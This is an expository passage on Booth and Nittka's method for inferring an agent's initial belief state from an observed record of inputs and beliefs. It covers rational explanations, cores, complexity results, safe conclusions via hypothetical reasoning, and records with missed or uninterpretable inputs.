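| 3 | ¬q ∨ ¬r | p ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r); p ∧ q ∧ ¬r; p ∧ ¬q ∧ r | ⊤ |

With the core ⊤, the agent would accept all three inputs. It would then have to believe ¬q on learning p ∧ q ∧ r, which is impossible. The algorithm therefore adds a core belief that the three are not all true. This isn't enough, because f drops the oldest input, p, and keeps q and r. The second pass excludes that combination as well, and the two exclusions together are equivalent to ¬q ∨ ¬r. Now r rules out q, so the last entry no longer causes a problem.

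In the third pass, the list contains λ₁ ⇒ s, λ₂ ⇏ s and two conditionals whose formulas are tautologies. The set U₀ starts with λ₁ → s. But λ₂ entails λ₁, so on learning λ₂ the agent would still believe s, which λ₂ ⇏ s forbids. The procedure therefore adds ¬λ₂. In the next round only the conditionals about λ₂ are left, and they add nothing but a tautology. If we use the core to simplify the result and leave out the tautologies, the rational explanation is

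[(p → (s ∧ ¬q)), ¬q ∨ ¬r].

Its belief trace is as follows:

| Moment | Beliefs | What the agent believes about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Before any input | (¬q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (p → (s ∧ ¬q)) | She can't be abroad and also have been seen in town. If her car is there, she is at work and not abroad. |
| After p | p ∧ s ∧ ¬q | Her car is there, she is at work, and she is not abroad. |
| After q | p ∧ q ∧ ¬r | Her car is there, but she is abroad, so the neighbour did not see her in town. |
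| After r | p ∧ r ∧ ¬q ∧ s | The neighbour saw her, so she is not abroad. Her car is there and she is at work. |

The explanation has the core ¬q ∨ ¬r because the agent drops q immediately after hearing r, and the revision rule allows this only if the core makes q and r incompatible.

The rational explanation includes the initial belief p → s because the agent believed s after hearing p, and p alone does not entail s. The record does not include any belief in p → ¬q, which Booth and Nittka infer from the second entry. If the agent had considered q possible after hearing p, it would have added q to its beliefs on hearing it and kept s. It lost s, so it must have believed ¬q before hearing q. In the rational explanation the agent also accepts p, and only an initial belief in p → ¬q could link p to ¬q.

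The final belief in s isn't in the record either. The agent still has its old formula p → (s ∧ ¬q), which the calculation skipped while the agent believed q. Once r has removed q, the formula is consistent with the agent's other beliefs again, and together with p it implies s. In this reconstruction, the agent stopped believing that Anna was at work only because it believed she was abroad.

### What is optimal

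Every explanation's core entails ▲∨(o), whatever its sequence. The guarantee for the sequence is more limited, because it holds only in comparison with other explanations whose core is ▲∨(o).

Let (Bel₀, …, Belₙ) be the belief trace of the rational explanation and (Bel′₀, …, Bel′ₙ) that of another explanation with the core ▲∨(o). Booth and Nittka prove that

if Belⱼ ≡ Bel′ⱼ for every j < i, then Bel′ᵢ ⊢ Belᵢ.

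The sign ≡ means logical equivalence. For i = 0 there is nothing earlier to compare, so Bel′₀ always entails Bel₀. An agent that really has the core ▲∨(o) therefore started with all the initial beliefs in the rational explanation, and possibly more. This follows directly from rational closure, since Booth and Paris prove that anything an agent believes without input under the closure is also believed in every ranking that satisfies the list.

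As long as the two traces agree, the guarantee also holds at the next step. At the first step where they differ, the rival ascribes strictly more belief to the agent. The theorem does not cover later steps, where the rational explanation may ascribe beliefs that the rival does not. Booth and Nittka chose to prioritise weak beliefs early in the record over weak beliefs at every step.

Several explanations can have the same core and the same optimal trace. A further theorem shows that, whatever the agent hears next, these explanations all predict every belief that the rational explanation predicts. The rational explanation of the passenger's record therefore leaves out old inputs such as p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, which don't affect the trace but could add a belief later. The result also covers any series of future inputs, since one combined input can stand for many.

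### How hard the calculation is

For a fixed core, the number of satisfiability tests needed to translate the record and build the sequence grows only polynomially with the size of the record. Each test checks whether a formula is true in at least one world, which is an NP-complete problem and can be slow.

Most of the algorithm's computation goes into repeatedly strengthening the core. Booth and Nittka give a record that requires exponentially many passes. In it, the agent hears n + 1 unrelated statements p₁, …, pₙ₊₁, one after another. The observer learns nothing about the agent's beliefs until the end, when it learns that the agent believes every statement is false.

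The core has to exclude every combination of truth values except the one where all the statements are false. The algorithm removes only one combination per pass, because the combined input always settles the truth value of every statement and αₘ excludes only that case. With two statements, the cores are ⊤, ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, ¬p₂ and ¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂. The number of cores doubles with each added statement, so a record with ten inputs takes the algorithm through 1,024 cores and one with twenty through more than a million.

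Since another algorithm might do better, Booth and Nittka also consider how hard the underlying questions are:

- Deciding whether a given state explains a record, or whether a given core is acceptable, is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class need at most polynomially many calls to an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step.
- Deciding whether a record has any explanation is in Σ₂ᵖ. A solver can guess a core and then use the oracle to check that it is acceptable. The proof has to show that a suitable core exists that is short enough to guess.
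- Deciding whether a given core is the weakest acceptable one is in Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ. To show that a core is not the weakest, it is enough to find that it is unacceptable or to guess an acceptable core that does not entail it.

Booth and Nittka leave open whether the last two problems are also hard for their classes, so these results give only upper bounds.

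### What "best" means here

The rational explanation is best in the sense that it is the least committed. It has the weakest core and, among explanations with that core, the weakest initial beliefs. Belief extrapolation, a method from Florence Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Jérôme Lang, uses a different standard and selects the history with the fewest changes. If p holds at one moment, q at the next and r after that, then in the selected history all three hold throughout.

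Booth and Nittka compare this with an agent that hears p, q and r in turn and believes each when it hears it. The rational explanation is [(), ⊤], with the trace (⊤, p, p ∧ q, p ∧ q ∧ r). This explanation changes the agent's beliefs at every step rather than ascribing a belief to it before there is evidence for one. Booth and Nittka call belief extrapolation credulous and their own approach sceptical.

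Assuming little about an agent's initial state can still lead an observer to attribute beliefs to it later. If the record shows only that the agent heard p, the rational explanation gives it no core beliefs and no initial opinions. The observer then concludes that the agent now believes p, because it had no reason to reject it. But an agent with the core belief ¬p would fit the record just as well, and it would not believe p. The method takes no account of how common a state is, although strong core beliefs may be common among the agents that an observer meets.

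The choice also doesn't depend on what the formulas mean. Booth and Paris prove that if rational closure contains θ ⇒ φ, it also contains θ ∧ ψ ⇒ φ for any consistent ψ whose variables appear neither in θ nor anywhere on the list. The passenger's record doesn't mention r, the variable for the connecting train being late. The rational explanation therefore predicts that if she learns both that the 9:40 is not running and that the connecting train is late, she will still believe that she is going to miss the connection, even though the delay should make her less sure.

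## How the rational explanation can be wrong about the agent

The prediction about the late connecting train may well be wrong. Nittka and Booth explain in a short 2007 summary of their work that such predictions can fail because any other explanation of the record might be the agent's true initial state. In their longer 2008 paper, they work through three cases where the rational explanation gets a good deal wrong. In all three, the record is accurate and includes every input, and the agent revises its beliefs exactly as the observer supposes, so the errors can't come from bad data or a wrong revision rule.

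### An input the agent rejects

The record in the first case is

o = ⟨(⊤, p, ∅), (¬p, ⊤, ∅), (r ↔ ¬p, r ∨ p, ∅)⟩.

Suppose p means that the museum is open today and r means that the gallery next door is open. The first input is a tautology, which changes nothing, so the agent must have believed from the start that the museum was open. It then hears that the museum is closed, and the observer learns nothing about its response. Finally, it hears r ↔ ¬p, which means that exactly one of the two is open, and it believes that at least one is open.

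Suppose the agent's true initial state is [(), p], so p is a core belief. The rational explanation is [(p), ⊤], in which the agent believes p but would give it up if told otherwise.

| Moment | Predicted beliefs, from [(p), ⊤] | Actual beliefs, from [(), p] |
|---|---|---|
| Before any input | p | p |
| After ⊤ | p | p |
| After ¬p | ¬p | p |
| After r ↔ ¬p | r ∧ ¬p | p ∧ ¬r |

The observer concludes that the agent accepted ¬p, when the agent rejected it. The last input links r to p, so the observer's mistake about the museum leads to a mistake about the gallery too. An observer who wants to find the agent will go to the gallery, while the agent is on its way to the museum. The predicted and actual final beliefs share only the input r ↔ ¬p and what follows from it.

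The problem is not visible in the record. Its last entry contains the belief r ∨ p, but any agent that accepts the last input, r ↔ ¬p, will believe this whatever it thinks about the museum, because r ↔ ¬p entails r ∨ p.

A different initial sequence would not have corrected the error either, because the error comes entirely from the core. Every agent with the core ⊤ accepts both ¬p and r ↔ ¬p, and so ends up believing their consequence, r ∧ ¬p.

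The case also shows why the optimality theorem for belief traces compares only states with the same core. The two traces agree before any input and after the first input. If the theorem covered states with different cores, the agent's actual beliefs after the second input would have to entail the predicted ones, so p would have to entail ¬p.

### Inputs that exclude each other

A wrong core can mislead the observer even when the agent accepts everything it hears. The second record is

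o = ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, q, ∅), (r ↔ p, ⊤, ∅)⟩.

Let p mean that Maria is chairing a session, q that Jonas is chairing it, and r that it starts at nine. The agent assumes that a session has only one chair, so its true initial state is [(), q → ¬p]. The observer works only with the formulas, where p and q are unrelated letters, and arrives at the rational explanation [(), ⊤].

| Moment | Predicted beliefs, from [(), ⊤] | Actual beliefs, from [(), q → ¬p] |
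|---|---|---|
| Before any input | ⊤ | q → ¬p |
| After p | p | p ∧ ¬q |
| After q | p ∧ q | q ∧ ¬p |
| After r ↔ p | p ∧ q ∧ r | q ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬r |

In the first two rows, the predictions are correct but incomplete. The error comes with the second input, when the observer predicts that the agent will add Jonas and still believe that Maria is chairing, but the agent replaces Maria with Jonas. With the third input, the mistake extends to the starting time.

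Under the revision rule, an accepted input survives the next one if the two are jointly consistent with the core. Since p and q are jointly consistent with the core ⊤, an observer who assumes this core has to conclude that p survives. Nittka and Booth point out that the agent may still believe an earlier input under one core but believe its negation under another.

To see how open the matter is, we can leave out the third entry and consider a language with only the variables p and q. Ten of the fifteen possible cores are then acceptable. With eight, the agent still believes p after hearing q. With the other two, ¬p ∨ ¬q (equivalent to q → ¬p) and p ↔ ¬q, it believes ¬p. The agent's initial sequence makes no difference, because the core and the two inputs settle both variables.

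This effect is harder to notice than a plain rejection. In the museum case, the observer could have found the mistake by checking whether the agent believed ¬p after hearing it. Here the record already contains that check for p and for q, and the agent passed both times. To find the mistake, the observer would have had to ask about the older input again after the newer one arrived.

### The right core and the wrong sequence

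In the third case the observer gets the core right. The record is

o = ⟨(p, q, ∅), (r, ⊤, ∅)⟩,

which we can read as the passenger's record with one more entry. The program tells her that the 9:40 is not running, and she believes that she will miss her connection. It then tells her that the connecting train is late, and she doesn't reply.

The rational explanation is still [(p → q), ⊤]. Suppose her true initial state was [(¬q, ¬r ∧ q), ⊤], meaning that she had first heard that she would make her connection, and later that the connecting train was on time and she would miss it.

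| Moment | Predicted beliefs, from [(p → q), ⊤] | Actual beliefs, from [(¬q, ¬r ∧ q), ⊤] |
|---|---|---|
| Before any input | p → q | q ∧ ¬r |
| After p | p ∧ q | p ∧ q ∧ ¬r |
| After r | p ∧ q ∧ r | p ∧ r ∧ ¬q |

The observer predicts that she still expects to miss her connection, but she now expects to make it. (Nittka and Booth print her last belief as r ∧ ¬q. By their definition of f she also keeps p, since p and r are consistent.)

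Her change of mind comes from the way f processes her old inputs. The formula ¬r ∧ q contradicts the news that the train is late, so the calculation skips all of it, including q. It then reaches the older input ¬q and accepts it, because q is no longer there to contradict it. If she had received the two halves of ¬r ∧ q as separate inputs, her initial state would have been [(¬q, q, ¬r), ⊤]. She would have had the same beliefs before and after the program's first message, but on hearing r she would have lost only ¬r and kept q.

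The observer settles on a world where p, q and r are all true. This world is on the top level in the rational explanation, because p → q is true in it and there is no reason in the record to place it lower. In the passenger's own ranking, however, it is on the bottom level, below all the worlds where q is false.

### How an early error affects later predictions

The observer had the passenger's core right, so the optimality theorem covered the first prediction, and the passenger did believe p → q at the start. But she also believed ¬r, so her initial beliefs were not equivalent to those the observer had attributed to her, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the later predictions. The next prediction, p ∧ q, was still correct, but the one after that was wrong.

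If an explanation leaves out one of the agent's beliefs, it can lead to wrong predictions later, because the missing belief may conflict with a new input. When an input is consistent with what an agent believes, the agent adds it and keeps everything else. The observer ascribed only p ∧ q to the passenger, saw no conflict with r, and predicted that she would simply add r. But she believed ¬r, and in resolving the conflict she gave up q as well.

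We can count how often this could happen. With the core ⊤, her responses to p and r depend only on how she ranks the four worlds where p is true. There are 75 such rankings, and in 29 of them she believes q after hearing p, as the record requires.

| What she believes about r after hearing p | Rankings | Keeps q after r | Has no view on q after r | Believes ¬q after r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not believe ¬r | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
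| She believes ¬r | 13 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The prediction therefore fails only if she already had a belief that the observer left out. Even then it may be right, since she keeps q in 5 of the 13 rankings.

This is a drawback of choosing the least committed explanation. An observer who ascribes fewer beliefs to an agent expects fewer conflicts, and so predicts that the agent will keep more of its beliefs. The observer usually can't tell when the guarantee stopped holding, because that would require a complete account of the agent's beliefs at each step. Nittka and Booth remark that the mismatch can easily occur in the initial beliefs, before the record begins.

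### Why another method would also make mistakes

Nittka and Booth say that predictions from the rational explanation are almost never safe, and that this is "inherent in the problem". The museum case supports them. An agent in the state [(p), ⊤] and an agent in the state [(), p] can both produce that record, but only the first accepts the input ¬p. Given this record, any other method that gives a single answer on whether the agent accepted ¬p must give the same one for both agents, so it will be wrong about one of them. An observer who chose the core p would be right about the second agent, the one on its way to the museum, and wrong about the first.

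More detailed records rule out some explanations but can still leave more than one. Liberatore studies histories that are fully known, with no core beliefs to mislead the observer, and even there different initial rankings can generate the same history. He suggests, much as Booth and Nittka do, that the more cautious choice is a ranking that places one world above another only when it needs to. He leaves open whether every history has a single least informative ranking under each of his four rules.

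The argument proves only that every method of this kind will be wrong about some agents. One method could still be wrong far more often than another. For example, if most people who believe that the museum is open would refuse to give up that belief, an observer who assumed the core p would make fewer mistakes.

### Predictions of rejection

We can still predict that the agent will reject any input that contradicts the weakest acceptable core, ▲∨(o), because the agent's true core entails it. For the same reason, the agent believes ▲∨(o) before, during and after the record.

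Predictions of acceptance have no such support, because the true core may be stronger than ▲∨(o) and exclude more. The observer's only possible mistake about acceptance is therefore to expect the agent to accept something that it rejects.

In the earlier example about Anna, the weakest acceptable core is ¬q ∨ ¬r. The observer can be sure that the agent will reject the message that Anna is abroad and the neighbour saw her in town this morning, but not that it will accept the message that her car is not in the car park. The core p ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r) is also acceptable for that record, and an agent with this core will insist that the car is there.

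Because of monotony, entries added at either end of the record can't overturn a prediction of rejection. Nittka and Booth note that adding beliefs or non-beliefs to existing entries can't overturn it either. However, an input that the observer missed in the middle of the record can overturn it.

In all three cases above, however, the weakest acceptable core is ⊤. No consistent input contradicts ⊤, so the observer could not predict the rejection of any input except a contradiction. To predict more, the observer needs a record of a response that an agent without core beliefs could not have given. Suppose the observer of the agent with the two chairs had also noticed that, on hearing about Jonas, the agent believed that Maria was not chairing. The second entry would then be (q, q ∧ ¬p, ∅), and every acceptable core would have to entail q → ¬p. The observer could safely predict that the agent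 would reject p ∧ q, the claim that both were chairing. The rational explanation would also change to [(), q → ¬p], which is the agent's true initial state, though the observer could not know this.

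## Testing whether a conclusion holds under every explanation

The prediction that an agent will reject whatever contradicts ▲∨(o) is reliable because it holds under every explanation of the record. Nittka and Booth apply the same standard to the agent's beliefs and call a conclusion safe if every explanation supports it. The agent's true initial state is one of the explanations, so a safe conclusion is true of the agent. For a record o, this means:

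- "The agent believed ψ after the i-th input" is safe if Belᵢ ⊢ ψ under every explanation of o.
- "The agent did not believe ψ after the i-th input" is safe if Belᵢ ⊢ ψ under no explanation of o.
- "The agent accepted φᵢ" is safe if Belᵢ ⊢ φᵢ under every explanation of o.

Safe conclusions are about what the agent believed, which may have been false. An observer can be sure the passenger believed she would miss her connection if the 9:40 was not running, even if a bus would in fact have got her there in time.

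The rational explanation is one of the explanations, so its predictions include every safe belief. The observer can therefore start from those predictions and check which are safe.

### Hypothetical reasoning

A record has too many explanations to check one by one. Nittka and Booth instead use a method they call hypothetical reasoning. To test whether the agent must have believed ψ after the i-th input, the observer does the following:

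1. Add ψ to Dᵢ, so that the record now includes the claim that the agent did not believe ψ.
2. Run the algorithm for the rational explanation on the changed record.
3. If there is no explanation, the conclusion is safe. If there is one, it is not.

To test a non-belief, the observer replaces θᵢ with θᵢ ∧ ψ. To test whether the agent accepted φᵢ, the observer adds φᵢ to Dᵢ.

The proof takes two lines:

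- A state explains the changed record exactly when it explains o and its Belᵢ does not entail ψ.
- So the changed record has no explanation exactly when Belᵢ ⊢ ψ under every explanation of o.

The method also depends on the algorithm finding an explanation whenever one exists, which it does. The original record must have an explanation too, because otherwise every conclusion and its opposite would pass the test.

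A record has no entry for the moment before the first input. To test an initial belief, the observer puts (⊤, ⊤, ∅) at the front, as if the agent had first heard a tautology. Since a tautology changes no beliefs, the agent's beliefs after this entry are the same as its initial beliefs. The observer can then add formulas to the new entry as usual. Similarly, to test a prediction, the observer adds an entry at the end for the input the agent is about to hear.

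### Two tests on the passenger's record

The passenger's record is ⟨(p, q, ∅)⟩. To test whether she believed p → q before the program's message, we run the algorithm on

⟨(⊤, ⊤, {p → q}), (p, q, ∅)⟩.

With the core ⊤, the list of conditionals contains p ⇒ q, ⊤ ⇏ (p → q) and a trivial conditional. The set U₀ starts with p → q. The agent would then believe p → q on learning ⊤, which contradicts ⊤ ⇏ (p → q), so the procedure adds ¬⊤, a contradiction. Every conditional now stays on the list, and the contradiction becomes the new core. The algorithm stops on the next pass and reports that there is no explanation, which means the conclusion is safe.

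If she had not believed p → q, her initial beliefs would have been consistent with p ∧ ¬q. When she heard p, the function f would simply have added it to those beliefs. They would still have been consistent with ¬q, so she could not have believed q.

To test whether she accepted p, we add p to the non-beliefs:

⟨(p, q, {p})⟩.

With the core ⊤, the procedure has to add ¬p to U₀, and ¬p becomes the new core. In the second pass the combined input is ¬p, and the list contains ¬p ⇒ q and ¬p ⇏ p. These do not conflict, so the algorithm returns a state with the core ¬p and the sequence (¬p → q), again leaving out a tautology. This state behaves exactly like [(q), ¬p], which represents the passenger who is certain that the 9:40 is running. Her acceptance of p is therefore not safe, and the returned state gives the observer a specific counterexample.

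In a finite language, the observer can find all the safe beliefs at a given moment by testing one world at a time. The observer adds the world's negation to Dᵢ, and if an explanation remains, the agent may have considered that world possible. The strongest safe belief is the disjunction of all such worlds. For the passenger after the message, these worlds are p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ q, and their disjunction is equivalent to q, which the observer already knew.

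Nittka and Booth note that the observer can also add several formulas at once. If both p and ¬p are in D₁, the passenger's record has no explanation, because under f an agent never suspends judgement on its latest input. The observer can therefore conclude that she had a view on whether the 9:40 was running, but not which view.

### Why safe conclusions are few

Some explanations describe an agent that learns nothing. Suppose a record contains no non-beliefs and its beliefs θ₁, …, θₙ are jointly consistent. Then all of them are true in some world, and we can take the core to be the conjunction that describes this world. An agent with this core has a fixed opinion on everything and believes each θᵢ throughout, so it explains the record.

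A belief can be safe only if such agents also hold it, whichever of these worlds we choose, so it must follow from θ₁ ∧ … ∧ θₙ. From a record of this kind, the observer can't safely ascribe a belief to the agent at any moment unless it follows from what the agent revealed at some point. Even the passenger's initial belief in p → q follows from q.

An observer can do better when the agent visibly changes its mind, because this rules out the agent with fixed opinions. In the record about Anna, ⟨(p, s, ∅), (q, ⊤, {s}), (r, ¬q, ∅)⟩, the agent hears that her car is in the car park (p), that she is abroad (q), and that a neighbour saw her in town (r). It first believes that she is at work (s) and then stops believing it. Testing the predictions of the rational explanation gives this result:

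| Moment | Predicted beliefs | Strongest safe belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before any input | (¬q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (p → (s ∧ ¬q)) | the same |
| After p | p ∧ s ∧ ¬q | s ∧ ¬q |
| After q | p ∧ q ∧ ¬r | q ∧ ¬r |
| After r | p ∧ r ∧ ¬q ∧ s | r ∧ ¬q |

The record doesn't state whether the agent accepted q or r, but we can safely conclude that it accepted both. If it had rejected q, its beliefs would not have changed and it would still have believed s. If it had then rejected r, it would still have believed q. We can also safely conclude that it believed ¬q just before it heard q, by the argument given when we first looked at this record.

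Whether the agent believes that the car is there remains uncertain throughout, because the state [(s ∧ ¬q), ¬p ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r)] explains the record and an agent in this state never believes it. The final prediction that Anna is at work doesn't hold under every explanation either. An agent in the state [(s ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r), ¬q ∨ ¬r] stops believing s on hearing q and doesn't regain the belief, because its only reason for believing s is a formula that also includes ¬r, which the neighbour's report contradicts.

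### Records with complete beliefs

Even a full account of what the agent believed after each input can leave its core open. As we saw earlier, the cores ⊤ and p both fit the record

⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, p ∧ q, ∅), (r, p ∧ q ∧ r, ∅)⟩,

even if each θᵢ is complete. We can express this completeness by adding to each Dᵢ the negation of every world where θᵢ is true. The agent then considers all those worlds possible and believes nothing beyond θᵢ.

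Every core between ⊤ and p fits too. The agent always believes its core, so p, its complete belief after the first input, must entail the core. In a language with three variables, the core must therefore allow all four worlds where p is true and may allow any subset of the four where p is false, which makes 16 acceptable cores.

The observer can now be sure that the agent will accept any input consistent with p, such as ¬q. But if a consistent input contradicts p, the observer cannot safely predict whether the agent will accept or reject it. Nittka and Booth conclude from the example that the agent's real core cannot be identified even under such severe assumptions. Their conclusion holds for this record, but not for every one. If the observer also knew that the agent had no opinions before it heard p, then ⊤ would have to entail the core, so the core could only be ⊤.

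The belief revision researcher Sébastien Konieczny suggested a more modest assumption to Nittka and Booth, namely that only the last recorded belief, θₙ, is complete. Then

θₙ ⊢ ▲ ⊢ ▲∨(o),

so the true core ▲ lies between two formulas that the observer knows. Predictions of acceptance, which were not safe before, become safe for every input consistent with θₙ.

Suppose the observer in the museum case from the previous section learns that the agent's complete final belief is p ∧ ¬r, meaning that the museum is open and the gallery is closed. With only the variables p and r, the number of acceptable cores falls from eleven to four: p ∧ ¬r, p, ¬r and p ∨ ¬r. The weakest acceptable core is now p ∨ ¬r instead of ⊤. The observer knows the agent's final belief but still can't tell whether the agent ever accepted that the museum was closed. An agent with the core p rejected this, while one with the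 core ¬r may have accepted it and changed its mind after the next input.

The observer can make further use of the assumption through hypothetical reasoning. If the rational explanation predicts a final belief that θₙ does not entail, the observer adds that belief to Dₙ and runs the algorithm again. Suppose the passenger hears p and believes q, then hears that the connecting train is late (r), and her complete final belief is p ∧ r. The rational explanation of ⟨(p, q, ∅), (r, p ∧ r, ∅)⟩ wrongly predicts that she still believes q. When the observer adds q to D₂, the rational explanation becomes [(p → (q ∧ ¬r)), ⊤], which predicts exactly p ∧ r.

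The weakest core is still ⊤, but we now know that after the first message she must have believed the connecting train was on time, or she would have added r and kept q. She believes p at the end, so her core can't exclude it, and she must therefore have accepted it. Nittka and Booth expect the procedure to narrow down the core in general, though not necessarily to a single formula.

### Cautious inference in default reasoning

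The same standard seems less attractive as an account of how someone should reason. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor ask which conditionals should follow from a list of defaults such as "birds normally fly". A cautious answer is to keep only the conditionals that hold in every ranking of worlds that satisfies the list. For an observer who knows that the agent's core is ⊤, these conditionals are the safe conclusions about how the agent would initially respond to each input.

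They prove that this answer is weaker than one might expect, because requiring agents to rank all worlds adds no new conclusions. If a conditional holds for every agent that satisfies the list and ranks all worlds, it also holds for every agent in a wider class that satisfies the list. Agents in this wider class may leave some worlds incomparable and need not obey rational monotonicity.

The proof starts with an agent in the wider class that satisfies the list but lacks θ ⇒ φ. φ is false in at least one of that agent's best worlds for θ. If we make this world the only best world for θ, the agent still satisfies the list and now has θ ⇒ ¬φ. Lehmann and Magidor then extend the agent's conditional beliefs until they obey rational monotonicity, without making θ impossible. The resulting agent has a full ranking and lacks θ ⇒ φ.

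This also yields a test much like hypothetical reasoning. The conditional θ ⇒ φ follows cautiously from the list exactly when adding θ ⇒ ¬φ would make θ impossible for the agent. This version adds the opposite belief rather than a non-belief, so the observer of a record can't always use it. If the passenger asks whether the connecting train is late, her record contains both r and ¬r as non-beliefs. Adding the belief ¬r would leave no explanation, but it doesn't follow that she believes r.

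Lehmann and Magidor consider the cautious answer "highly unsuitable" because it so often violates rational monotonicity, as in the earlier example, where it includes p ⇒ q but not p ∧ r ⇒ q. They argue that any satisfactory method should yield at least the rational closure. They also consider a compromise that adds to the cautious answer only more specific versions of its conditionals, as p ∧ r ⇒ q is of p ⇒ q. But for some lists, no such additions can make the answer satisfy rational monotonicity.

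The two approaches agree on what the agent believes without any input, since rational closure adds no beliefs in that case, but they differ on how the agent responds to inputs. If the passenger's core is ⊤, hearing p and then r has the same effect as hearing p ∧ r, so the prediction that she keeps q is the conditional missing from the cautious answer.

Lehmann and Magidor's objection applies more strongly to a reasoner than to an observer. A reasoner who can't get from p ⇒ q to p ∧ r ⇒ q has to give up ordinary conclusions whenever she learns an irrelevant detail. An observer who leaves open whether the passenger has the second conditional is only acknowledging that the passenger's reply doesn't settle it.

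### Is the standard too strict?

An observer still has to act, and safe conclusions may not be enough to act on. The travel program can't safely conclude that the passenger believed its message about the 9:40. If it acted only on safe conclusions, it could not assume she was looking for another train, although she probably needs one.

The standard is so strict partly because a single explanation, even a far-fetched one, can defeat a conclusion. An explanation in which the agent has a fixed opinion on everything counts as much as one in which she is an ordinary traveller. This is a good reason not to require that a conclusion always be safe before acting on it. The program loses little if it offers the passenger a later train and she replies that the 9:40 is standing at the platform. A court deciding what a defendant knew has much more to lose from a wrong guess, so the strict standard makes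 sense there.

The observer can also test a conclusion under a stated assumption. If we assume that the passenger's core is ⊤, then she accepted p, because an agent with this core accepts every consistent input. Testing with a fixed core also takes less computation, because the observer builds the sequence for the changed record only once and checks whether its last formula is a tautology. This avoids repeatedly strengthening the core, which can take exponentially many passes.

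Such a conclusion is only as well supported as the assumption behind it, but the observer knows which assumption that is and can withdraw the conclusion if, for example, the passenger turns out to be looking at the 9:40 as she speaks. Where no single assumption seems secure, the observer could apply a less strict standard and ask how probable a conclusion is across the explanations.

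## Records with gaps and wrong assumptions about the agent

So far, the set of explanations has depended on a complete record and on the revision rule f. If the observer missed an input, or if the agent revises its beliefs in some other way, the agent's true initial state may not be among the explanations. A conclusion can then hold under every explanation and still be false of the agent.

### Statements the observer did not understand

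Suppose a stranger says something to the passenger in a language the observer doesn't speak, and she nods and repeats the phrase. The program then tells her that the 9:40 is not running (p). She replies that she will miss her connection (q) and that the stranger's phrase was wrong. Nittka and Booth write such a record with a placeholder χ for the part the observer can't interpret:

⟨(χ, χ, ∅), (p, q ∧ ¬χ, ∅)⟩

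The observer doesn't know what the placeholder χ means but recognises it when it comes up again, as a language learner might recognise an unfamiliar word. A placeholder can also stand for part of a statement. An observer who caught only the first half of a sentence could write the input as p ∧ χ, where p is the half they caught.

To look for an explanation, we replace χ with a new variable x and run the usual algorithm. Nittka and Booth prove that if the algorithm finds no explanation with x, then no meaning of χ allows one. Suppose χ means φ, and a state with the core ▲ explains the record. If we add x ↔ φ to the core, the agent treats x exactly as it treated φ, so the record with x has an explanation too.

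In the first pass, the agent would have to believe ¬x on learning x ∧ p, which is impossible. The algorithm therefore adds p → ¬x to the core, and the second pass gives the rational explanation

[(p ∧ ¬x → q), p → ¬x]

with the belief trace (p → (¬x ∧ q), x ∧ ¬p, p ∧ q ∧ ¬x).

According to this trace, the passenger believed after the stranger's remark that the 9:40 was running (¬p). To test this, we add ¬p to the non-beliefs in the first entry. The algorithm then finds no explanation, so the conclusion holds whatever the stranger said. If she hadn't believed ¬p, she would have added p to her beliefs and kept χ, but she gave χ up. The observer still can't tell whether she learnt ¬p from the stranger or already believed it.

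The core p → ¬x contains the invented variable x. To get a core in the observer's own vocabulary, we keep only the consequences that don't mention x. These are all tautologies, because p → ¬x is true whenever x is false, whatever the values of p and q, so the resulting core is ⊤. This core explains the record if the stranger's phrase itself implied that the 9:40 was running, because the phrase's meaning then conflicts with p and the core doesn't have to supply the conflict.

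The same reduction works for every record of this kind that has an explanation. The reduced core is acceptable for some meaning of the placeholders, and every acceptable core entails it, whatever the placeholders mean. Suppose ▲ is acceptable when χ means φ. Then ▲ ∧ (x ↔ φ) entails the core that the algorithm computed. But x ↔ φ fixes the value of x without constraining the other variables, so ▲ alone must entail the reduced core. The observer can therefore safely predict rejections without learning what χ meant.

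Nittka and Booth suggest testing statements in the known vocabulary rather than searching for the best meaning of χ, because both the core and the belief trace depend heavily on that meaning. Even knowing the agent's complete final belief may not help determine what χ meant. If the agent hears p ∧ χ, then hears ¬p and ends up believing only ¬p, χ could have meant anything.

### Inputs the observer missed

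An observer may also stop watching for a while, or talk to the agent in several sessions without knowing what it heard in between. Nittka and Booth expect such gaps to be the norm in real applications. They represent a possible missed input with the entry (χ, ⊤, ∅), which leaves open both what the agent heard and how it responded. The entry (χ, χ, ∅) would also record that the agent accepted the input.

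Suppose the program tells the passenger that the 9:40 is not running, and she believes she will miss her connection. A few minutes later it repeats the message, and now she believes she will make it:

⟨(p, q, ∅), (p, ¬q, ∅)⟩

As it stands, this record has no explanation. If she accepted p the first time, she learns nothing from the repetition, and if she rejected it, she rejects it again. Her beliefs stay the same either way, and she can't consistently believe both q and ¬q. But perhaps a friend rang her between the two messages to say that the connecting train would wait if the 9:40 didn't run, that is, p → ¬q. With this unrecorded input added, [(p → q), ⊤] explains the record. After the call she believes p ∧ ¬q, because p → ¬q is newer than p → q, and the repeated message doesn't change that.

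Here the missing explanation at least warns the observer that something may be wrong. In other cases, a record with a gap has a perfectly good explanation that is false. Let p mean once more that Maria is chairing a session and q that Jonas is chairing it, and take the record

⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩.

As we saw earlier, every acceptable core for this record entails q → ¬p, so the observer can safely predict that the agent will reject the claim that both are chairing. Now suppose that someone told the agent between the two inputs that Maria was ill and would not be chairing. The complete record is

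⟨(p, p, ∅), (¬p, ¬p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩

and its weakest acceptable core is ⊤, as Booth and Nittka point out. In a language with only p and q, two cores are acceptable for the shorter record and seven for the longer one. The agent may have no objection to two chairs, so the prediction of rejection is no longer safe.

Adding entries at either end of the record cannot weaken the core, by monotony. If [ρ, ▲] explains a record that begins with the input φ, then [ρ · φ, ▲] explains the record without that entry, because φ is now part of the agent's past. Deleting the last entry only removes a condition that the explanation had to meet. We can't move an input from the middle into the initial state in this way, because the agent gave its first response before receiving that input.

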